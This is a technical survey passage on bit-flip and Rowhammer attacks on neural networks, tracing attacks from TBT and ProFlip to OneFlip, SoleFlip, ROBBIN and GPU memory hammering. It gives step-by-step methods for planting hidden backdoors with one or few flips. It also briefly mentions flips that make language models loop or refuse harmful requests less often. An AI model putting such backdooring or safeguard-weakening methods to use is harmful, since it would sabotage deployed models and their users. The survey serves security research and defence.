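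An attacker doesn't always need to know the weights. Quantised models keep a few parameters in a more precise format, and *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes CoarseHammer, an attack that flips random bits only in those parameters. In the four language models tested, these parameters account for less than 0.04% of the parameter bits. Within 64 flips, the attack reduced each model to random guessing in at least 81.5% of runs. The most resistant model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, needed a median of 24 flips in the successful runs. When the flips could land anywhere in the model, 64 of them had the same effect in at most 12.5% of runs, because nearly all hit the quantised weights and did little harm.

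CoarseHammer ruined six convolutional networks with even fewer flips, succeeding within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. The language models took more flips because they store their high-precision parameters as floating-point numbers, where most of the bits belong to the mantissa and barely matter. CoarseHammer's attacker falls between Hong and colleagues' surgical and blind attackers, because they must be able to hit the right region of memory but not a particular bit.

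Scaling factors are also vulnerable, because an 8-bit weight stays within its narrow range only if Δ is intact. If a model stores Δ as a 32-bit floating-point number, flipping its highest exponent bit multiplies every weight that shares that Δ by 2¹²⁸. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) proposes a defence that protects only the quantised weights, and it treats corrupting a scaling factor as a separate kind of attack.

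A model that suddenly produces gibberish is easy to notice, and its operator can reload the weights. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SilentStriker*, therefore looked for flips that make a model worse at its tasks but keep its text fluent. Earlier attacks chose flips that raised the perplexity of the output, which inevitably made the text look unnatural. Xu and colleagues instead chose flips that made the important words in the model's answers less likely, and required the output to still read naturally.

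Other bit-flip attacks have goals besides causing wrong answers. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes flips that make a model generate text in an endless loop, which could tie up the server. It targets mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called the router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. Researchers have also shown that a few flips can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

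Two studies from November 2026 extend this work beyond the weights of a single known language model. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) examines models that process images and text and are built on a public language model. The attacker chooses a bit by studying the public model and flips the corresponding bit in the image-and-text model without seeing its weights. This resembles Hong and colleagues' attack on retrained classifiers, but the two models may use different scaling factors, so the same flip can change a weight by different amounts. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) studies bit flips in the key-value cache, where a language model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. Several requests can share parts of this cache, so one flipped bit could affect more than one user's answer even if all the weights are intact.

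## Bit flips that plant a backdoor: from 84 flips to one

The Bit-Flip Attack makes a network guess at random after about a dozen flips, so its users soon notice. In the same year, Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *TBT*, looked for flips that leave the network working except on images with a trigger. They presented their method, the Targeted Bit Trojan, as the first way to plant a backdoor in a network already in use by flipping bits. It needed between 84 and several hundred flips. Later attacks reduced the number to one, partly by finding better bits and partly by relying more on the trigger to change the network's output.

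### Retraining a few weights and counting the bits

The attacker prepares the attack on a private copy of the network. This requires white-box access, including knowledge of how the network stores its 8-bit weights, and a small batch of labelled images (128 in the main experiment). The attacker doesn't need the training data or any information about how the owner trained the network.

The first step is to choose neurons. The last-layer weight w_tj connects the activation a_j to the score of the target class t. The attacker runs the sample images through the network, calculates how the loss L depends on each of these weights, and keeps the n weights with the largest values of

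|∂L/∂w_tj|

The attacker then computes a trigger that excites the neurons behind the chosen weights, much as the Purdue group did. The search adjusts the pixels of a small patch to minimise

Σ (10 − a_j)²

over the chosen neurons, so it tries to bring each of their activations to 10.

Only then do the weights change. The attacker retrains the n chosen weights, and no others, to minimise

ℓ(G(x), y) + ℓ(G(T(x)), t)

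The first term keeps the altered network G accurate on clean images, and the second makes it classify images with the trigger as the target class. Finally, the attacker compares the old and new weights bit by bit to find the bits that differ, which they must then flip in the victim's memory.

The number of flips has little to do with how far a weight moves. With a scaling factor of 0.05, raising a weight from 0.35 to 0.40 changes the stored integer from 7 (00000111) to 8 (00001000), which takes four flips. The toy road-sign backdoor raised a weight from 0 to 3.2 with one flip. Rakin and colleagues' retraining didn't account for this difference. It flipped about four bits in each weight it changed, roughly as many as replacing the weights with arbitrary values would have.

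### What 84 flips cost

The main experiment used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a 10 × 10 pixel square in the corner of a 32 × 32 image.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91.9% | not applicable |
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
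| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

In their abstract, Rakin and colleagues report a 92% success rate from flipping 84 of the network's 88 million bits. They also say the network keeps its normal accuracy on clean inputs, but with 84 flips that accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that this is an "aggressive" attack, suited to an attacker who doesn't mind the loss. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs about 400 flips.

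The way the attacker chooses neurons may contribute to this loss. For a weight in the last layer, the derivative is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so neurons that are already active on ordinary images rank higher. The toy classifier's idle neuron h3 is the ideal place for a backdoor, but it would rank last because it is zero on every ordinary photograph.

The results also varied with the target class. With class 1 as the target, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images and clean accuracy stayed at 91.7%. With class 6, both figures were about 81%, but moving the trigger to the opposite corner raised attack success to 96.4% and clean accuracy to 87.9%. The attack performed poorly on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, where clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to 73.9% and only 73.8% of triggered images got the target label.

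Still, the method changed far fewer weights than earlier attacks. On another CIFAR-10 network, Rakin and colleagues compared it with a version of the Purdue attack that changed 5,120 weights. Their attack changed 150 and succeeded almost as often, 93.2% of the time compared with 93.7%, though clean accuracy was about two points lower.

### ProFlip: choosing one weight at a time

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *ProFlip* that the Targeted Bit Trojan fixes in advance how many weights to change and does not try to reduce the number of bit flips. Their attack changes one weight at a time, checks the result after each change and stops as soon as the backdoor works well enough.

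They also gave the trigger a second task. The search for its colours minimises

λ₁ · (average of (10 − a_j)²) + λ₂ · ℓ(F(T(x)), t)

where F is the unaltered network and the λ's balance the two aims. The first term excites the chosen neurons, as before. The second looks for a patch that fools the network without any flips, like a universal adversarial patch. On ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the finished trigger sent 51% of images to the target class before the attacker had touched a single weight. On VGG-16, it did so for 85%. The flips only had to supply the rest.

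To choose a weight w, the attacker multiplies the derivative of the attack's loss by the largest increase that the weight allows:

score(w) = |∂L/∂w| · (w_max − w)

Here w_max is the largest magnitude among the layer's weights. Keeping the changed weight within this limit leaves the scaling factor unchanged. The score is zero if raising the weight would make the backdoor worse. Suppose w_max is 6.35. A weight of 5.00 with a derivative of −0.3 scores 0.3 × 1.35 = 0.41, while a weight of 0 with a derivative of only −0.1 scores 0.1 × 6.35 = 0.64. The attacker chooses the second weight because it can be raised further.

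The attacker then tries about 20 evenly spaced values for this weight and keeps the one that gives the best combination of clean accuracy and attack success. The bits to flip are those that differ between the old and new values. If the success rate on the sample images is still below 94%, the attacker recalculates and picks the next weight.

Chen and colleagues backdoored a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 by flipping 12 bits in two weights, five in one and seven in the other. The attack succeeded on 97.9% of images, and clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 90.3%. The fair comparison is with the Targeted Bit Trojan's 413 flips rather than its 84, because the 413 flips kept clean accuracy at a similar level. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 15 flips produced a success rate of 94.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

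Searching beyond the last layer also helped. In the two VGG-16 networks, the best values to change were biases in an earlier layer. This is probably why ProFlip worked on the house numbers, where the Targeted Bit Trojan had failed. ProFlip needed 20 flips there for a success rate of 94.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 3.3 points.

The flip count depends heavily on the trigger's size. With a patch covering 11.8% of the image, three flips were enough, but a patch covering 6.25% took 42 flips and still succeeded on only 91% of images. The count also depends on the target class. One of the ten classes needed four flips in a single weight, and others needed 12.

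*Hardly Perceptible Trojan Attack against Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2022) reduced the number of flips slightly further, to 10 on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 98.7% and no measurable loss of clean accuracy. Its main contribution was a hard-to-see trigger instead of a bright square in the corner.

### Bits that change the answer for one image

An attacker who targets only one image doesn't need a trigger. In *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021) looked for bit flips that make a network misclassify a single chosen, unaltered input. This isn't a backdoor, but their method chooses bits more rigorously than the attacks that rank weights by their derivatives.

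They changed only the last-layer weights that lead to two classes, the correct class s and the target t. Let m be the highest score that the unaltered network gives the image for any class except s. The attack should lift the target's score above m and push the correct class's score below it, each by a margin d:

L₁ = max(0, m + d − score_t) + max(0, score_s − m + d)

For the bright red stop sign in the toy classifier, the scores are 1.4 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit", so m = 0. With d = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6. A second loss, L₂, measures the errors on a set of other images. The attacker minimises

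L₁ + λ · L₂, with at most k bits flipped

Both losses are necessary. Flipping b₆ of the weight from h1 to the speed-limit score would raise that weight from 0 to 3.2 and change the answer for this sign, but also for every other stop sign, because 3.2·h1 is always larger than 2·h1. L₂ rules out such a flip. Real networks have hundreds of neurons before the last layer, so an attacker has a better chance of finding weights that matter for one image and hardly affect the rest.

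Each bit must be 0 or 1, which makes the problem hard because ordinary optimisation moves in small steps. Bai and colleagues therefore described the permitted values geometrically. Two bits have four possible settings, which are the corners of a square. These corners are the only points that lie both in the square and on the circle that passes through them. The same is true of a cube and a sphere in any number of dimensions. Bai and colleagues could therefore let the bits take fractional values during the search, while alternately pulling them towards the cube and the sphere until they settled on a corner.

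On ResNet-18 and ImageNet, the attack succeeded for every image tested, with 7.37 flips on average, and it reduced accuracy on other images by 0.09%. *TFL*, a 2026 study, notes that bit-flip attacks on language models had mostly lacked such control over particular outputs.

*One-bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) reduced the average to one flip, but under a very different threat model. The attacker takes part in training and releases a network that behaves normally but is one bit flip away from a malicious version. A user who trained their own network would be safe from this attack.

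### Attacking a network whose last layers are private

All of these attackers know the entire network. But companies that use transfer learning often leave a public network's early layers (the encoder) unchanged and train only the last layers (the decoder), which they keep private. *Tossing in the Dark* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) presents Groan, an attack on such systems. The attacker has white-box access to the encoder but knows nothing about the decoder. The attacker can also submit images to the finished system and see the predicted label, but not the probabilities.

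The attacker can flip bits only in the encoder, so they must predict how the flips will change the hidden decoder's output. To do this, they train a substitute decoder on the system's outputs. Random images worked poorly for this training, so Wang and colleagues submitted images the substitute was unsure about, which show where the real decoder switches from one label to another. Later they added images that carried a provisional trigger and lay close to the border of the target class. Training the substitute took 3,000 queries for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

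The attacker then alternates between improving the trigger and choosing another bit to flip. The trigger must fool the substitute and also excite the encoder outputs that most strongly indicate the target class, which makes it more likely to work on the real decoder. The choice of bits minimises

ℓ(G(T(x)), t) + α · ℓ(G(x), y)

where α sets the importance of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues tied it to the progress of the attack:

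α = (attack success rate / clean accuracy)²

and kept it between 0.01 and 1. At a success rate of 10% and a clean accuracy of 85%, α is about 0.014, so the search concentrates on planting the backdoor. At a success rate of 80%, α is 0.89, and protecting clean accuracy counts almost as much. With α fixed at 1, every useful flip cost too much accuracy, and the success rate never rose above 2.3%.

| Network | Images | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy before and after | Attack success rate |
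|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 11 | 87.7%, 86.7% | 89.3% |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 20 | 88.1%, 83.5% | 93.1% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 14 | 88.4%, 84.5% | 91.4% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 27 | 76.0%, 72.5% | 84.7% |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 85 | 78.9%, 76.6% | 89.4% |
| ViT-H | ImageNet | 136 | 79.9%, 76.0% | 91.6% |

ViT-B and ViT-H are vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small squares. ViT-H has 632 million weights, over seven times as many as ViT-B, but needed fewer than twice as many flips.

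The figures are somewhat worse than ProFlip's, partly because errors in the encoder spread through the later layers. In the three CIFAR-10 networks, training the substitute on the same number of random queries instead lowered the success rates to between 54% and 67% and reduced clean accuracy much more.

Private last layers therefore give less protection than a company might expect. But the attack works only if the company uses the public encoder exactly as published and shares its in-memory copy with the attacker's program. The attacker also needs a few thousand images similar to those the company trained on.

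### OneFlip: choosing the weight first and the trigger second

The attacks that need several flips were designed mainly for quantised networks. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduces OneFlip, an attack that plants a backdoor in a network with 32-bit floating-point weights by flipping a single bit.

They first experimented on ResNet-18, setting each weight in the last layer, one at a time, to a value between 1 and 40. To simulate a trigger, they raised that weight's input activation to 2. For many weights, any value from 1 to 30 had little effect on clean accuracy but sent most triggered images to the target class. A network has far more weights than it needs, so some of them hardly matter for ordinary images.

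However, a single flip cannot set a weight to 10. Most weights lie between −1 and 1. Flipping the highest exponent bit of such a weight would ruin the network, and flipping a mantissa bit changes the weight too little. Flipping one of the other seven exponent bits has an intermediate effect, because it cannot raise the weight to 2 or more.

Li and colleagues look for positive weights in which exactly one of these seven bits is 0. Flipping that bit turns the exponent into 01111111, which means a factor of 2⁰, so the new weight lies between 1 and 2. For example, a weight of 0.75 is stored as 1.5 × 2⁻¹, with the exponent 01111110. Flipping the exponent's last bit gives 1.5 × 2⁰ = 1.5. Weights between 0.5 and 1 double, those between 0.25 and 0.5 grow fourfold, and those between 0.0625 and 0.125 grow sixteenfold. A weight of 0.15625 is unsuitable because its exponent, 01111100, has two zeros among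 the seven bits.

Suitable weights are common. In the CIFAR-10 network, 789 of the last layer's 5,120 weights fit the pattern, and each class in the four networks tested had at least 27 such weights. The attacker flips each candidate on a private copy, tests the copy on 1,024 clean images, and rejects the candidate if accuracy drops by more than 0.1 percentage points.

Because the flipped weight remains below 2, the trigger has to supply most of the effect. Earlier attackers had fixed or computed a trigger and then searched for bits to match it. Li and colleagues reversed the order: they start with a weight and fit the trigger to the neuron whose activation it multiplies. The trigger consists of a pattern δ and a mask m, as in the patched images described earlier, except that the mask can take values between 0 and 1 and so make the pattern faint. The search minimises

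Σ ℓ(softmax(a(T(x))), e) + λ · ‖m‖

where a(T(x)) is the list of activations entering the last layer, and e is a list with a 1 for the chosen neuron and 0 for all others. The first term makes this neuron much more active than its neighbours. The second keeps the trigger hard to see.

In an illustrative example, the chosen neuron connects to the target class with a weight of 0.75 and to a rival class with a weight of 0.9. The bit flip raises the target-class weight to 1.5.

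| Contribution to a score | Ordinary image, activation 0.4 | Image with the trigger, activation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Target class before the flip (weight 0.75) | 0.3 | 15 |
| Target class after the flip (weight 1.5) | 0.6 | 30 |
| Rival class (weight 0.9) | 0.36 | 18 |

On an ordinary image, the flip adds only 0.3 to the target's score, which rarely changes the answer. Without the flip, the trigger raises every class's score, but the rival's rises more than the target's. With both the flip and the trigger, the target's score rises by 30 and the network picks the target.

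The experiments also show that the attack needs both the trigger and the flip. On CIFAR-10, the trigger alone sent 14.3% of images to the target class, and the flip alone sent 10.2%, which is about the share of test images that belong to that class. Together they sent 99.96%.

### How well one flip works

| Images | Network | Clean accuracy before | Loss, in points | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
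| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| German traffic signs | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On average, the attack succeeded on 99.6% of triggered images and lowered clean accuracy by 0.06 points. These averages cover only the combinations of weight and trigger that had already worked on all of the attacker's sample images. That is a reasonable way to measure the threat, since an attacker would also discard the combinations that failed, but it doesn't mean that any suitable weight will work.

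In an example from the material that Li and colleagues published for checking their results, flipping one bit in the CIFAR-10 network raises a weight from about 0.107 to 1.707. Clean accuracy falls from 86.43% to 86.40%, and the trigger works on every test image.

Li and colleagues also adapted the Targeted Bit Trojan to floating-point weights, where it needed more than 2,000 flips. That total exaggerates the single-flip attack's improvement because it includes every mantissa bit changed by retraining, most of which barely affect a weight's value. A universal adversarial pattern, which needs no flips, is a more informative comparison. Computed from the same number of images, it succeeded on 29% to 56% of inputs, so the single flip makes a large difference.

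The preparation took 24 minutes for CIFAR-10 and three days for ImageNet on a data-centre graphics processor. George Mason University's *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), a web page about the attack, describes a car that ignores a stop sign and a thief whose glasses fool a face-recognition gate, but the researchers tested only digital triggers, not printed stickers or physical glasses.

### Scanning and retraining against OneFlip

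Li and colleagues call OneFlip resilient to defences, but the evidence is uneven. They did not run Neural Cleanse or any other backdoor scanner on the altered networks. They argue instead that users scan a network before deploying it, when the bit has not yet flipped, and that an attacker can attack between later scans. Rakin and colleagues had made the same argument for the Targeted Bit Trojan. The argument is sound on timing, but it does not show whether a scan after the flip would find the backdoor.

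If the owner trains the network a little further, all the weights change slightly, and the bit that the attacker selected may no longer have the right effect. The experiments included up to five rounds of retraining, after which the attacker also tried the other exponent bits of the same weight, except the highest. On CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate fell to about 13%, barely above the 10% for a network without a backdoor. On the other three datasets, it fell to between 1% and 5%.

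The best combination of weight and trigger still succeeded on about 99% or more of images in every case, because the old triggers still activated their neurons in the retrained networks. But the researchers found it by testing every combination. A real attacker without the new weights would have to try flips on the victim's machine and check the answers, and each failed attempt could leave another weight altered. Retraining is therefore a better defence than the word "resilient" suggests, if the owner keeps the new weights private.

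### SoleFlip: one flip in a quantised network

Li, Luo and Zeng (2025), three of the same researchers, extended the idea to quantised networks in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*. Their attack, SoleFlip, also picks a promising weight and flips one of its bits. The effect of a flip is easier to predict when weights are integers. In an 8-bit weight that is zero or positive, changing b₆ from 0 to 1 gives the largest possible increase, 64 steps, as in the toy classifier.

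SoleFlip plants a backdoor with one bit flip, whereas ProFlip needed 4 to 12 on CIFAR-10, depending on the class. On CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet, SoleFlip succeeded on 98.9% of triggered images on average, and the average loss of clean accuracy rounded to 0.0%. Storing weights as small integers therefore doesn't protect a network against a single well-chosen flip.

This time the researchers did run Neural Cleanse on the altered networks. The scanner reconstructs a possible trigger for every class and looks for one that is unusually small. In the examples in the supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip*, the reconstructed trigger for the target class looked no different from the others. This is direct evidence that at least one scanner can miss such a backdoor even after the flip.

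### Why a single flip can still be out of reach

An attack that needs few flips may still be impossible on a real chip. The attacker searches for bits on their own copy of the network, where every bit is equally easy to change. Wang and colleagues point out that the simulations of the Targeted Bit Trojan and ProFlip assumed the attacker could flip any bit of the network. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* adds that such searches assume the attacker can move the chosen data onto the right part of the memory and change nothing else there.

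Where the flips lie can matter more than how many there are. ProFlip's 12 flips fall into two bytes, so the attacker would need five weak memory cells in one byte and seven in another, each failing in the right direction. Groan needed 48 flips on average, but Wang and colleagues spread the flips out and searched only among bits that could be flipped in their memory, so Groan may well be easier to carry out than ProFlip.

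OneFlip and SoleFlip need only one memory cell that flips from 0 to 1, and an attacker who can choose among many suitable weights is more likely to find a match. Li and colleagues reproduced the flip on two kinds of memory, but they rate the practical risk as low because many companies keep their weights confidential and the attacker's program has to run on the same physical machine as the network.

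## Rowhammer on real machines: which flips the memory allows

Tiny manufacturing differences determine which memory cells Rowhammer can flip and in which direction, so even two memory modules of the same model have different weak cells. The attacker cannot move those cells but can try to influence which weights are stored in them.

Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. A page of that size holds 4,096 weights of 8 bits each or 1,024 of 32 bits. The operating system can put a page almost anywhere in physical memory, but the order of the bits within it stays the same. To flip the 700th bit of a page of weights from 0 to 1, an attacker needs a page-sized block of physical memory whose 700th cell flips from 0 to 1, and has to get the operating system to put the page there.

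### DeepHammer: ruining networks on real memory

The Bit-Flip Attack ruined image classifiers with about a dozen simulated flips. Two of its inventors then tried the idea on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) first hammered their own memory and recorded about 600,000 weak cells and the direction in which each one flipped. Their search ranks a network's bits by their derivatives, as before, but skips any bit that cannot be flipped in one of the recorded memory pages. It also takes at most one bit from each page of weights.

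Between 2 and 24 flips reduced all 12 networks to roughly random guessing. Two flips cut the accuracy of MobileNet-V2, a compact network, from 72.0% to 0.2% on photographs in 1,000 classes. Three larger networks needed more flips when the attack was restricted to those the memory allows. ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 24, 23 and 23 flips, compared with medians of 13, 11 and 11 in the simulated attack.

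The attacker does most of the work in advance. Testing one of the module's 16 banks took about five hours, and finding a suitable set of bits took two minutes. The attack took less than ten minutes for every network. Restarting the computer made part of the record of flippable cells wrong, because the memory controller scrambles data with a new random key each time it starts. Cells that had flipped from 0 to 1 now flipped from 1 to 0, but their positions stayed the same, so the attacker could correct the record in a few minutes.

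Extra flips weakened the attack, even though it was meant only to do damage. More than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two weak cells, so Yao and colleagues developed a hammering method that avoids unwanted flips.

They also simulated sturdier memory by discarding most of the recorded weak cells. With only 0.1% of them left, the attack still made AlexNet and VGG-11 collapse, but not VGG-16 or ResNet-20. ResNet-20's 270,000 weights fill fewer than 70 pages, so the attacker has few ways to match its most sensitive bits with weak cells.

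### One chosen flip per page

Planting a backdoor is harder than causing general damage because the flips have to change particular weights and leave the rest of the network intact. Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, examined how often real memory allows this. They tested six DDR4 chips and used published records for 14 DDR3 chips. The chips averaged from 1 to 109 weak cells per page. In one 128 MB region, 381,962 cells could flip, or 0.036% of the total.

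Suppose a page has S bits, n of which can flip, and the attacker has tested N pages. The chance that at least one page can flip k chosen bits is roughly

1 − (1 − n/S · (n − 1)/(S − 1) · …)^N

with one fraction for each of the k bits. Tol and colleagues set n to 34, the number of weak cells they found in one page. Both S and N are 32,768 in their example. One chosen bit is then almost certain to find a match, but the chance is 3% for two bits and 0.003% for three.

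The estimate is too high for that region, which averaged about 12 weak cells per page, not 34. With 12, the chance for two bits is about 0.4%. On the most vulnerable DDR4 chip, with 109 weak cells per page, the same formula gives about 30%. An attacker may therefore be able to flip two chosen bits on a page on some chips, but can't count on it.

The earlier backdoor attacks fail when only one bit can be flipped per page. The Targeted Bit Trojan changes only the last layer, which fits on a single page in the three CIFAR-10 networks that Tol and colleagues tested, so an attacker can make only one of the flips it requires.

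Their own attack spreads the changes out. It divides the weights into groups of whole pages, one for each intended flip, and picks the weight with the largest derivative from each group. It then retrains only these weights while adjusting the trigger. The loss gives clean accuracy and the backdoor equal weight, as in the Targeted Bit Trojan. At regular intervals, the attack reduces each weight's change to a single bit by keeping only the change to the highest bit that differs. For example, if retraining has changed 1101 to 1010, the lower three bits differ. Changing only the highest of them gives 1001, which lowers the weight by 4 instead of 3. The loss jumps after each rounding, and further retraining brings it down again.

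| Network | Attack | Flips wanted | Success if every bit could flip | Flips possible in memory | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Retraining all weights | 172,891 | 99.98% | 33 | 91.8% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Targeted Bit Trojan | 44 | 95.4% | 1 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Don't Knock | 10 | 94.6% | 10 | 89.0% | 92.7% |
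| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Targeted Bit Trojan | 543 | 99.98% | 1 | 73.8% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Don't Knock | 1,475 | 98.2% | 1,475 | 68.9% | 96.2% |

Tol and colleagues describe their attack as the first to plant a backdoor in a classifier by running Rowhammer on real hardware. The 91% clean accuracy and 94% success rate in their introduction come from simulation. On the hardware, clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.0%, and the attack succeeded on 92.7% of images. The ImageNet attack reduced accuracy more, by 7.2 points, and required a flip on about a quarter of the network's pages, which takes about ten minutes at 0.4 seconds of hammering per flip.

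The hammering also flipped cells that the attack had not targeted. A gentler pattern reduced these extra flips to about four per page, and Tol and colleagues expected them to do little harm because 8-bit weights tolerate random errors well.

### ROBBIN: designing the backdoor around the chip

Roy and colleagues found that the extra flips can do considerable harm, especially on chips with many weak cells. Their attack, ROBBIN, places the weights in memory after accounting for every flip that the particular chip will produce.

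They tested three 8 GB DDR4 modules and found weak cells in 7.1% of pages on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron and 60.9% on the Samsung. Brief hammering flipped a different number of cells each time, but after about 500 refresh periods the number settled and the same flips recurred. An attacker can therefore make a fault map, which lists the cells on each page that flip from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

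ROBBIN starts with a trigger, computed much as in ProFlip, and gives every bit of every weight a score. Let g be the derivative of the backdoor's loss with respect to a weight. In an 8-bit weight, the lower bits score

|g| · 2^b

where b is the bit's position, counted from 0 on the right. The top bit scores only 0.5 · |g|. Roy and colleagues chose this factor by judgement, along with similar ones for 32-bit weights that favour the exponent. To score a page of memory for a page of weights, ROBBIN adds up the scores of all the stored bits that the memory page would flip.

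A page with a single four-bit weight is enough to show the method. Let the weight be 0101, or 5, and let |g| be 0.2. From left to right, the bits score 0.1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The fault map lists four pages of memory:

| Memory page | Weak cells | Flips when it holds 0101 | Score | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | b₁ from 0 to 1 | b₁ | 0.4 | 0111 = 7 |
| B | b₂ from 0 to 1, b₀ from 1 to 0 | b₀ | 0.2 | 0100 = 4 |
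| C | b₂ from 1 to 0 | b₂ | 0.8 | 0001 = 1 |
| D | b₃ and b₁ from 0 to 1 | b₃ and b₁ | 0.5 | 1111 = −1 |

On page B, the weak cell at b₂ has no effect because that bit is already 1. If the backdoor needs a larger weight, only page A helps, although it ranks third. Page C has the highest score but lowers the weight. The score doesn't reflect this because it uses the size of g without its sign. Page D has the same useful flip as A, but an extra flip of the top bit spoils it.

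ROBBIN therefore uses the score only to shorten the list. For each page of weights, it takes the 20 highest-scoring memory pages, applies all of each page's flips to a copy of the network, and measures clean accuracy and attack success. It keeps the memory page that raises the success rate most without pushing clean accuracy below a set limit. If none of the 20 helps, it assigns the weights to a memory page without weak cells. The search then moves on to the next page of weights, and stops when the backdoor works well enough.

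For the 32-bit ResNet-20, which fills 265 pages, the short list cuts the number of tests from about 4.9 million to at most 5,300, even on the module with the fewest weak pages. When Roy and colleagues left the extra flips out of the calculation, the success rate couldn't pass 50% without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

They compared ROBBIN with Don't Knock on 8-bit weights and with OneFlip on 32-bit weights, using the same three modules:

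| Network | Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | ROBBIN | about 90% | 85.4% on average |
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | Don't Knock | 83.1% to 87.0% | 80.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | ROBBIN | above 90% | 91.4% on average |
| VGG-16, 8-bit | Don't Knock | 62.8% to 63.1% | 91.8% on average |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | ROBBIN | about 90% | about 85% |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | OneFlip | 66.7% on the worst chip | 64.2% on the worst chip |
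| VGG-16, 32-bit | ROBBIN | above 90% | above 85% |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | OneFlip | 70.1% to 85.6% | 52.5% to 75.2% |

ROBBIN's success rate stayed close to 90% on all three modules, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. It also hammered fewer pages than Don't Knock. For the 8-bit ResNet-20, it used 13 to 16 pages instead of 45 to 50.

OneFlip worked well for ResNet-20 on the module with the fewest weak cells but did worse on the other two. A stray flip in the exponent of a 32-bit weight can damage the whole network, so the near-perfect accuracy that Li and colleagues measured after one flip doesn't hold on memory that flips several bits at once. The comparison may understate OneFlip's performance, because every attack had to use a trigger of the same size in the same place, whereas OneFlip normally fits its trigger to the chosen weight.

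In ROBBIN's own tests, ResNet-20 lost about five points of clean accuracy, which an attentive owner could notice. The trigger alone also accounted for much of the attack's success. When the researchers kept ResNet-20 off all the weak pages of one module, so that no bits flipped, the trigger still sent 62% of images to the target class with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights. The flips raised these rates to 95% and 90%.

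On the larger ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 84.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.7% of ImageNet images. Clean accuracy on ImageNet fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. The initial 88.8% is far above the 76.1% that Tol and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so the two groups probably measured accuracy differently.

### Graphics processors have their own memory

All of these experiments ran the networks on a computer's main processor (CPU). Most large networks run on graphics processors (GPUs), which usually have separate memory. This memory is harder to hammer because it responds more slowly, refreshes more often, and has a layout that manufacturers keep secret.

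Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, overcame these obstacles on one card, NVIDIA's A6000, which uses GDDR6 memory. They hammered four banks for about 30 hours each and found eight weak cells. They found none in the same tests on an A100, a data-centre card with a different kind of memory, or on an RTX 3080 in a laptop.

Two of the eight cells lined up with the highest exponent bit of weights in 16-bit floating-point format. The researchers made up to 50 attempts, each time shifting the victim's data by a random distance so that the flip hit a different weight. In the most damaging attempt, one flip lowered the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71% to less than 0.1%. None of the eight cells lined up with the highest exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, so the flips did no serious damage to networks in that format. The researchers did not plant a backdoor, and eight weak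 cells would have given them few weights to choose from if they had tried.

The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error correction, which stores extra bits that let the memory repair a single wrong bit. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, the advice covered workstation and data-centre cards from seven product families, and nobody was known to be exploiting the weakness. Lin and colleagues found that error correction on the A6000 slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and took up about 6.5% of the memory.

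The advice held for about a year. The same three researchers and a colleague, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a much more intense way to hammer graphics memory:

| Attack | Card | Flips per gigabyte, error correction off |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
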